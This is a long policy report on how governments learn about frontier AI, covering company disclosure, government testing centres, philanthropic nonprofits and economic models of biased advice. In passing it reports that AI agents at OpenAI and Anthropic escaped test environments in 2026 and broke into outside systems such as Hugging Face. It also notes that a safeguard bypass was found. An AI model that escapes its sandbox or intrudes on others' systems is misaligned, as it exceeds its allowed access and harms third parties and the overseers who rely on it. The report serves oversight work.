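# Who informs governments about AI: philanthropic funding of policy and safety nonprofits, and dependence on industry information

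## What do governments need to know about AI, and who tells them?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence, buy it or defend against its misuse make decisions about systems they did not build and mostly cannot inspect. They learn about these systems from the companies that build them, technical bodies inside government, universities, and nonprofits funded by foundations and wealthy individuals. The companies know the most, because they train the models and keep the records. They also earn their money from the models, so they have a stake in the rules.

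People who debate how governments learn about AI tend to make two claims. One is that governments depend on the companies for what they know, which would be false if a government laboratory could find out what it needs on its own. The other is that philanthropy offers a second source of information by funding nonprofits that study AI from outside the companies. That would be false if the nonprofits saw only what the companies chose to show them, or if donors decided what the nonprofits said.

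### What a policymaker has to find out

Most of the debate concerns frontier models, meaning AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among its examples for March 2025, and both companies have released stronger models since.

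Governments need to know what current AI models can do, because whether a company may offer a model to everyone depends on it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic itself decided to keep its model Mythos from the public and give it only to a group of American companies, because it was so good at finding critical vulnerabilities in software, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). A government that wanted to make that decision would need the same facts, which it often lacks. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Ben Garfinkel, who directs the research nonprofit, wrote that decision-makers often lack essential information even about present capabilities. For instance, people still dispute whether AI makes any form of terrorism meaningfully easier.

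Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, estimated the stakes of that dispute. Suppose AI systems raised the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work reached similar medians, though with high uncertainty. The 10-point increase is an assumption, so somebody has to measure the real figure before a minister can use the result.

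Predicting what the next models will do is harder still. Lawmakers need to consider the AI trajectory, the expected path of AI capabilities and their effects over the coming months and years, when deciding which models a law should cover. Some laws cover only models whose training used more than a set amount of computation, and a threshold that covers three models this year may cover thirty by the time the law takes effect. GovAI researchers have forecast how many models will pass various thresholds through 2028. Forecasts of AI progress can be badly wrong. In another GovAI project, on biological risk, models had already crossed capability thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.

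Policymakers also need to know how companies use their models internally before release, so that they can decide whether legal duties should begin at release or earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instruction) had broken into other organisations' systems during the companies' own security tests. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered those tests. House Democrats afterwards asked OpenAI how it monitors its agents during testing, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

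Governments also need to know whether safeguards work, including the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, the filters around it, and the monitoring of its behavior. A government might reasonably leave companies to police themselves if the safeguards work, but the case for compulsory audits gets stronger if nobody outside the companies can tell. Both approaches had support in 2026. Reuters mentions a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. The White House preferred a voluntary accord, in which technology companies agreed to work with independent auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

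### Four suppliers of answers

AI companies learn about their models by training them, testing them and watching how people use them, and customers and investors pay for this work. Much of what outsiders read comes from system cards, the reports in which companies describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release. Companies largely choose what goes into these cards, so researchers at GovAI and elsewhere have proposed STREAM, a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Companies also inform officials through less visible channels. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, set up a consortium in 2024 to gather advice on measuring AI safety, and it grew to about 280 members, including companies and universities. NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's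 *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

Governments' own technical bodies, which taxpayers fund, learn about AI by testing it. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and an American centre inside NIST, now called CAISSI. Their most valuable work is testing models before release, which independent evaluators also do. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre gets access through voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It is also industry's main point of contact in government and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Those other duties give it reasons to stay on good terms with the firms it examines.

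University researchers mostly study models that are already public, either by querying them or by downloading those that developers release for free. Their funding comes from tuition, endowments and public research grants, and sometimes from companies or philanthropists. Governments can also consult them directly. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, for advice on governing AI. In the resulting report, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. They listed the subjects on which outsiders lacked information, including how companies acquire data, how they test models before release and what effects the models have afterwards. Academics could identify these gaps with their own expertise, but filling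 them would require the companies' records.

Nonprofits draw on published material, surveys of experts, forecasts and their own experiments. Some are independent evaluators, organisations outside both the AI companies and government that test models or investigate incidents. Companies may give these evaluators inside access. Donors pay for much of the nonprofits' work. Many of the nonprofits are founder-funded organisations, paid for mainly by people who grew rich by founding technology companies or joining them early. The field's largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gets most of its money from a co-founder of Facebook. GovAI, one such research group, grew from 11 to 17 researchers in 2025 and put 74 people through its three-month fellowships that year.

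These suppliers overlap. GovAI answers requests from government bodies writing public policy and from AI companies writing their own safety policies. People who left its training programmes in 2025 went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and UK AISI. These moves spread knowledge to places that need it. But a nonprofit and a company may hold the same view because they hire from the same small pool of people, so an official who hears it from both may not have heard two independent opinions.

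### Why access and staff are different problems

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. Most regulated industries have one, but regulators can often reduce it on their own. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* offers car safety as a comparison. The US car regulator crash-tests vehicles with dummies, publishes the data and sets standards from it. It can obtain a car without the manufacturer's help, but an unreleased frontier model is usually on computers that its developer controls.

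Agents widen the asymmetry because it is hard to tell from their results how they got there. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who works on evaluating agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may pass the agent even though a full list of its steps would show a huge mistake along the way. When a company uses agents internally, that list is in the company's logs.

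The capacity gap is the difference between the technical staff, money and access that a government body has and what its tasks require. Disclosure alone does not close it, because an agency could receive every log it asked for and have nobody who can read them. A well-staffed laboratory is also of little use if no developer will let it test their models. The right remedy therefore depends on which problem a country has. Garfinkel calls expertise and staffing in key institutions, especially government bodies, "uncomfortably scarce", and the American centre runs on $10 million a year.

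### Charities, advocacy groups and super PACs

American law sorts politically active organisations by what they may do with their money. Two of the three types are named after paragraphs of the tax code. The third, the super PAC, is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

| | Charity: 501(c)(3) | Advocacy nonprofit: 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
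|---|---|---|---|
| Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income | Yes | No | No |
| Lobbying on legislation | Within limits | No fixed limit, if it serves the group's purpose | Not its function |
| Backing or opposing candidates | Forbidden | Allowed, but not as the main activity | Its main purpose |
| Public disclosure of donors | Generally no, though private foundations must name theirs | Generally no | Yes |

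Most research nonprofits are charities, which can do only a limited amount of lobbying. Nonpartisan analysis does not count toward that limit, and neither does technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing. A charity can therefore explain to a Senate committee what a model can do as often as the committee asks, and uses some of its lobbying allowance only when it urges senators to vote for a particular bill. Private foundations are more restricted and pay a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying.

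A donor can fund a charity for research, a sister 501(c)(4) for campaigning, and a super PAC. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC has to name the group, but the group's own donors can often stay anonymous. "Philanthropic influence" can therefore mean a tax-deductible gift for a study of biological risk or an undisclosed gift behind an election advertisement, and a criticism of one does not necessarily apply to the other.

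### From voluntary commitments to Senate letters

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release and share information about risks. An executive order that autumn required companies to give the government safety data on advanced systems. In November 2023 Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, and NIST established the US AI Safety Institute.

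Donald Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports. The American institute survived, but that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Its main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

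The US government then moved back towards testing. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and Mythos seems to have prompted the change, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). In September Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A June 2026 House bill text from the House Science Committee Republicans (2026) would write the centre into law under another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

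That summer's incidents made the supply of information a political issue. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models on 30 July. On 10 August House Democrats demanded details from both companies and complained that Anthropic had "yet to release the relevant logs", according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. In September Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to judge its models' risks, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

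Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation the same week. His letter to OpenAI drew on an assessment by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. METR said it had taken no payment from OpenAI for the work, but OpenAI had limited what it could see. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Hawley also objected that OpenAI had redacted important details and that the assessors could not query the main model involved.

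Other lawmakers wanted to hear from experts in person, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists the speakers as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. None of them spoke for an AI company. Asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). That is one eminent scientist's judgement of where AI is heading, and few members of Congress can check it. Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026).

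## What do AI companies know that governments do not?

People who think governments depend on AI companies for their picture of the future usually reason in four steps.

1. Good AI policy needs a view of the AI trajectory, because a law takes months or years to write and will apply to models that nobody has built yet.
2. The best evidence about the coming months lies in models that companies have trained but not released, in their plans for the next training runs, and in their records of how much AI speeds up their own work.
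3. The companies hold that evidence and mostly decide who sees it.
4. Official forecasts therefore inherit the companies' choices about what to tell.

Governments can lack this information even if no company lies. A company with a stake in the rules may shade its account, but an honest company also leaves things out, if only because nobody in government knew to ask. This argument applies only to what AI will be able to do in the coming months. Governments collect their own statistics on employment and crime, and nobody, inside a company or out, has good evidence about models ten years away.

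*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early case that governments should measure AI themselves. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, which he had co-founded. They wanted permanent government teams to test AI products on the market and track published research, because they considered convening experts whenever a question came up "too ad-hoc and slow". Without such teams, they predicted, the information gap between companies and governments would widen, new products would surprise policymakers, and lawmakers would respond hastily. They also expected companies to fund measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests.

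They proposed a modest remedy in which governments would study what an ordinary customer could buy. In a footnote, they ruled out privileged access to company information. That was reasonable when AI researchers posted most of their papers openly, but it would not give governments access to unreleased models, which now provide much of the best evidence.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, restated the problem in 2026 while arguing for a larger budget for the American testing centre. It said that companies keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret for competitive reasons, and that what does become public tends to circulate among experts without reaching most agencies. Officials get few briefings, which IFP calls "high-level and sanitized". IFP's example of an unanswered question is whether AI systems already running on the government's most sensitive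 networks have exploitable vulnerabilities. It says nobody has the resources to find out, so secrecy is only part of the problem it describes.

### What companies publish, share and keep

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, listed what developers could report and who should receive it. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the list is a fair guide to what information a developer has. The paper proposes that developers give details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments, because those details are commercially sensitive. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive safety test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards.

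Companies are most forthcoming about capabilities. They publish test results when they release a model, but outsiders can often make little use of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies gave little detail on their methods, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. If the questions were in the training data, the model may be reproducing memorized answers.

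Governments see some models before the public does. Under the American centre's testing agreements, which have covered five companies since May 2026, developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what the model itself can do. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Next Web. But a company can withdraw at any time, and the centre cannot demand a model or stop a release. Companies also keep to themselves what they observe while a model is in training, and any model they decide not to submit. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists.

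The public learns much less about how companies use their models internally. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose little about how their models are used even after release, and outsiders see even less of a model that only staff can use. Testing agreements help little, because a tester with access to a model can find out what it can do, but not how many copies the company is running, what work it gives them or which systems they can reach. The public learned about some of this in July 2026 only because agents had broken out of the companies' tests.

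Information about AI incidents is incomplete. The public AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Wider use and more reporting could both have contributed. Kolt and colleagues point out that such databases cover tangible harms from systems already in use but leave out near misses and vulnerabilities. Near misses may be more useful for forecasting, since they give some idea of what a slightly better model would have done.

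Companies also largely decide when to tell a government about an incident. In one incident involving OpenAI, a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A duty to report would have made no difference until OpenAI learned of the access, though better monitoring might have. OpenAI then knew about it for between 10 and about 40 days before telling the government. A company may need part of that time to establish what happened, but officials could have used it to look for damage.

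Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is useful for forecasting because models have tended to improve predictably as it grows. Whittlestone and Clark cited this regularity, known as scaling laws, as a sign that governments could anticipate future systems. To do so, governments would need to know how large the next training runs will be. President Biden's 2023 order, since repealed, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration describes its June 2026 order as voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Companies seldom publish their training compute. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, reported 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024, less than a hundredth of Biden's threshold, and had stopped disclosing the figure by 2025.

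### How much AI research does AI do?

If AI models take over the work of building better AI models, progress may speed up, and forecasts that extend the past trend would then underestimate it. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends that governments watch research automation in particular and be ready to restrain development before any company has a system that can automate AI research.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on how much of their own work AI does. In *When AI builds itself*, from June, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from below 1% in February to 26% in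 August. In *Research acceleration*, also from September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The companies took all of these measurements themselves. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI defined the intern and then used its own measurements to conclude that it had built one. Help Net Security reported that month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

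An official who reads the 26% figure still does not know how much faster Anthropic is working. Suppose the figure is a share of working time, tasks are done one after another, Claude finishes its share instantly, and people take as long as before on the rest. A project would then take 74% as long, so research would run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if people spent the saved hours supervising Claude and correcting its mistakes. It could be well above 1.35 if Claude ran experiments in parallel that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Unlike a government, Anthropic can narrow this range using its own project records.

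The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the level. Some of it could come from changes in how staff assign tasks or in how the rating model applies the word "leads". Checking this would require only a random sample of the tasks, the rating rules, and a few competent people to rate the sample again. A government that uses these figures in a forecast without such a check is relying on the company's own grading, though it would have even less information if the companies had published nothing.

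### Who had access to Claude Mythos Preview, and when?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *The Zero-Day Monster*, in the newsletter aicentral, says the public first heard of the model in late March, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed internal documents. In the week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, four other AI developers and two security companies. An Anthropic official told Bloomberg that the company had also briefed senior officials on everything the model could do in attack and defence, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI*. At launch, Anthropic gave access to twelve partner organisations and about forty other groups that maintain critical software.

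Federal agencies got Anthropic's Mythos model at very different times. By mid-April the Commerce Department's testing centre was examining the model's hacking ability, and three congressional committees had held or requested briefings, according to The News International's *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic’s new ‘Mythos’ model*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, was using it in April, according to an Axios report cited in NDTV's *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*. On 14 April the federal chief information officer e-mailed other departments that his office was setting up protections so that they could begin using Mythos, but he did not promise access or give a date.

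The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the country's power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, had to wait until about 10 June for full access to Mythos Preview, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, published on 17 June. The White House does not seem to have had a settled plan. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, reported on 10 June that agencies' technology chiefs had no clear direction on how to obtain the model. A day later, Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, described the question of CISA's access as still open. Agencies could also lose access they already had. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*,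 reported on 23 June that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to a later model.

The nine weeks between the April launch and CISA's access probably delayed the discovery of security flaws in government code. CISA went on to scan that code with Mythos, and two of Reuters' sources said the audits had already uncovered a large number of vulnerabilities, according to NDTV.

About fifty outside organisations, chosen by Anthropic, had the model before CISA did. But secrecy does not fully explain the delay, much of which arose within the government. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove safeguards against use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A judge blocked the designation in March, but the dispute continued. IFP adds that the government had more than a year of warning that models were approaching this level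 of hacking ability.

Officials learned about this model when the company told them, as we would expect from the four-step argument, but they had plenty of warning about where the technology was heading.

### How fully do companies disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they make public about their flagship models. The 2025 edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it in October 2026. The edition's 100 indicators cover the data and computation behind a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company for a report on its practices, and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

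The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. This group includes several of the companies whose next models governments most want to foresee, and on average it publishes roughly a third of the information the index covers.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the fall in 2025 is not a direct comparison because the team changed the indicators and added new companies. Much of the 2024 rise also came from a change in method, since companies could for the first time submit information they had not published before. Most companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 did score lower in 2025: Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14 and Anthropic by 5. The new indicators may explain part of those losses, but they cannot explain why some companies stopped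 disclosing facts they had disclosed earlier, as AI21 Labs did with its training compute. These withdrawn disclosures are the strongest evidence of a real decline.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses the 16 companies that signed the Biden-era commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators and gives a company a point for each one that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every company reported on its models' capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their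 models.

A zero in this study means the researchers found insufficient public evidence, so a company that briefed officials in confidence could still score zero. The study's cut-off also predates the 2026 testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. For the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), the average score is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds, so the average cannot exceed 21%, and the abstract's figure must be closer to the truth. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both this study and the transparency index, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if separate teams had produced them.

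### Could governments find out without the companies?

Anybody can run public benchmarks, and independent groups use them to plot trends over several years. As long as a trend holds, a government can project it forward without inside information from AI companies. Private information matters most when the trend changes. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never developed working exploits by itself on tasks where Mythos succeeded consistently, according to aicentral. An official who tested only Opus 4.6 could have guessed that hacking ability would improve, but would have had little reason to expect so large a jump that spring.

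Sceptics can also reply that what companies know does not stay secret for long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months, after which outsiders can examine something comparable. But closed models improve in the meantime. Mozilla estimates that the length of task they can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so over the lag it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. Officials who studied only downloadable models would always be studying systems that handle tasks a little over half as long as the best closed models can. Any time that a company spends using a model internally before release adds to the lag.

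A lag of several months matters more for some decisions than for others. Congress usually needs longer than that to pass a law, and by then most of what companies were keeping secret when it started is public. CISA cannot wait that long, because it has to find flaws in government software before attackers get an equally good model. The four-step argument is weak here because it starts from laws that take years and then relies on evidence about the coming months. The argument works best for urgent decisions about releases and cyber defence, and it works for legislation mainly where a law depends on what companies plan to train next.

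Chips and electricity are harder to hide than software, because frontier training takes buildings full of processors that officials can trace through planning applications, grid connections and chip sales. Whittlestone and Clark recommended that governments track who controls computing power. Officials can use such records to estimate the largest training run a company could do, but not to learn how it divides its chips between training, experiments and paying customers, or whether it has found methods that produce a better model on the same hardware. *The Closing Window* calls for mandatory reporting of hardware stockpiles, which suggests that officials cannot yet count the chips from outside.

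Rival companies have a motive to expose one another. Axios reported that in June 2026 Amazon, which builds its own models, flagged a way around a model's safeguards that eventually led to export controls on Anthropic. But rivals have their own interests at stake, and they usually see a competitor's model only once it is available to customers. Companies also tell each other things that they may not tell governments. In the study by Wang and colleagues, nine of the 16 companies got the point for sharing information with other companies, while only two got the point for sharing it with the government.

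People who leave AI companies know about unreleased models and future plans, and they can explain what the published figures leave out. Their knowledge goes out of date within months, and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can pass on, which is one reason *The Closing Window* asks for whistleblower protections. A government can also hire them. Collin Burns left a research job at Anthropic, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to run the American testing centre. According to The Next Web, the White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic.

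## What goes wrong when the informant has a stake?

When a government asks an AI company how dangerous its models are, the company has a stake in the answer because it will be subject to the resulting rules. The company may answer honestly, but officials who cannot check the answer have to decide how much of it to believe. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s and found that the value of such advice depends mostly on how much the two sides' interests differ and whether anyone can verify what the adviser says.

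### Advice that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel modelled an informed adviser who sends a message to a decision-maker, whose decision then affects them both. The adviser can send any message without penalty and the decision-maker cannot verify it, so economists call this "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel showed that an adviser whose interests differ from the decision-maker's will reveal only which of a few ranges the truth falls in. The decision-maker can learn more as their interests get closer.

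An example with invented numbers shows why. It uses the formulas for a simple version of the model in Wolitzky's *Cheap Talk* (2024), an MIT lecture. Let t be the right strictness for a safety rule, from 0 (no rule) to 1 (a ban). The company knows t, while the government knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The government wants to set the rule at t. The company wants it set at t − 0.1, and the government knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wanted.

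The government cannot rely on exact reports here. If it believed them, a company that knew the right value was 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the rule it wanted. The government would expect this and add 0.1 to every report, so the company would subtract another 0.1, and so on until the government could learn nothing from the reports.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the company says only "low" or "high", with the border at 0.7. When the government hears "low", it knows t is between 0 and 0.7 and sets the rule at the midpoint, 0.35. When it hears "high", it sets the rule at 0.85. A company that knows t is 0.8 wants a rule of 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it says "high". If t is 0.6, it wants 0.5 and says "low". At exactly 0.7 it wants 0.6, which is equally far from both rules. The company never gains by giving the wrong message, so the government can believe it.

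With no advice, the government would set the rule at 0.5, and its mean squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083. With two messages, the error falls to (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or 0.031. The company's message removes more than half of the squared error, but the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is still 0.18. The largest errors happen when the right strictness is just below the border between the two messages. If it is 0.69, the company says "low" and the government sets a rule of 0.35, about half as strict as it should be.

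The number of credible messages depends on the company's bias, the gap between the rule it wants and the rule the government would want if it knew the facts:

| Company's bias | Credible messages | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | 0.083 | 0.29 |

Suppose a company knows exactly how strict a rule should be, but wants it to be weaker than that by a quarter of the strictness scale. The government should not believe anything the company says about how strict to make the rule.

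The last column can be used to judge other sources. At a bias of 0.1, a government does better by simply adopting an unbiased measurement than by relying on what the company tells it, as long as the measurement's typical error is below 0.18, which is almost a fifth of the whole scale. A public laboratory or a nonprofit with no stake of its own can therefore be a more useful adviser than the company, even if it knows much less.

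The company also loses when the government can't trust its reports. Its mean squared loss in the example is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the government could trust exact reports. Wolitzky notes that both sides in this version of the model prefer more informative communication. A company might therefore welcome outside inspection out of self-interest, at least if it had to decide before it knew what the inspectors would find.

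The model assumes that the government knows exactly how biased the company is, which real governments do not. The example also assumes that the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium, although there is always another in which the adviser's messages carry no information and the government ignores them. And with squared losses, a rule that is too strict is as bad as one that is too lax by the same amount, which seems wrong for a rule meant to prevent an engineered pandemic.

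A biased adviser can sometimes credibly convey more information when there are several things to report. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who has two goods and only wants to make a sale. The seller's praise for either good is worthless, but the seller can credibly say which is better, because they don't care which one the buyer takes. Similarly, a company that wants as little regulation as possible might honestly tell officials whether its model poses a greater risk in hacking or in biology, if rules on either would cost it about the same. But Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are. If the company slightly preferred one kind of rule, it could base its answer on that preference instead of the actual risks.

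### What changes when officials can check?

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied a different case, in which a party can withhold information but the decision-maker can verify whatever the party discloses. The decision-maker can then learn all the relevant information, even from a party that would rather hide it.

Suppose several companies have tested their models on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (very dangerous), with equal numbers at each score. They may publish their scores or keep quiet, but they cannot fake them. If the government at first assumes that a silent company has an average score of 3, companies that scored 1 or 2 will publish. The remaining companies now average 4, so those that scored 3 will publish too. That raises the average to 4.5, so those that scored 4 will also publish. Only companies that scored 5 gain nothing by publishing,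 so the government can infer their score from their silence.

This works if the government is sceptical and well informed, including about what the companies want. If it is not, Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between informants is generally not enough. Competition can make up for a naive or ignorant decision-maker when the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each has a reason to disclose what the other would hide, or when the decision-maker is trying to advance the informants' own welfare. In other settings, the government needs both competing informants and its own scepticism.

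Governments can verify only some of what AI companies tell them. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, and the American testing centre can check claims about the unreleased models that companies submit to it. But officials have no comparable way to check how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads, or whether a company has had near misses it did not report.

Officials can reasonably be sceptical of a company's silence only if they know it has something to disclose. They often do not know which tests a company has run, so they cannot tell whether a silent company got a bad result or has no result. If "we did not test for that" is an acceptable answer, companies also have a reason not to test. A law requiring particular tests would remove this excuse, because officials would know that a result existed.

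The companies' interests are only partly opposed. They compete for customers and sometimes expose each other, as Amazon did in June 2026, but they often want similar things from regulators. Each also knows far more about its own models than about anyone else's, which limits the evidence it can use to correct a rival's account. Nonprofits that favour strict rules do have opposed interests, but they usually lack the private information needed to correct what companies say.

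Wolitzky describes another way to use competing advisers when both know the truth. The government asks each separately and, if their answers differ, makes a decision that both dislike, so both have a reason to be honest. This might work for two companies that have built very similar models, but it fails for facts that only one company knows.

### A true score and an inflated claim

Even when anyone can verify a test score, the company's interpretation of it may be wrong. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), shows this with GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Question Answering), a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly.

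The brief considers three claims that a developer might make after its model scores well:

- The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The benchmark mostly supports this, because experts wrote the questions and the results carry over to similar graduate-level tests.
- The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, such as tests in medicine and engineering and questions without a list of answers to choose from.
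- The model has a general ability to reason. The benchmark largely fails to support this. A developer would have to test other kinds of reasoning, such as logical puzzles, and show that scores on GPQA go together with scores on established tests of reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues describe their scoring of these claims as subjective, and another expert might rate the second more generously. But the gap between the first claim and the third is large, and a developer can go from one to the other without misreporting a single answer. The unravelling argument implies only that the score will be published, and officials may still not know how little it proves.

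The gap matters because some laws already rely on benchmarks, including Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which uses them to help classify models by risk. If a test does not measure what matters for safety, regulators may believe a dangerous model is safe or restrict a harmless one. The brief recommends requiring developers to say which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone uses their AI systems in critical areas such as healthcare. An official who can't run the tests can still begin such a check by asking what the company claimed, what it measured and whether the two match.

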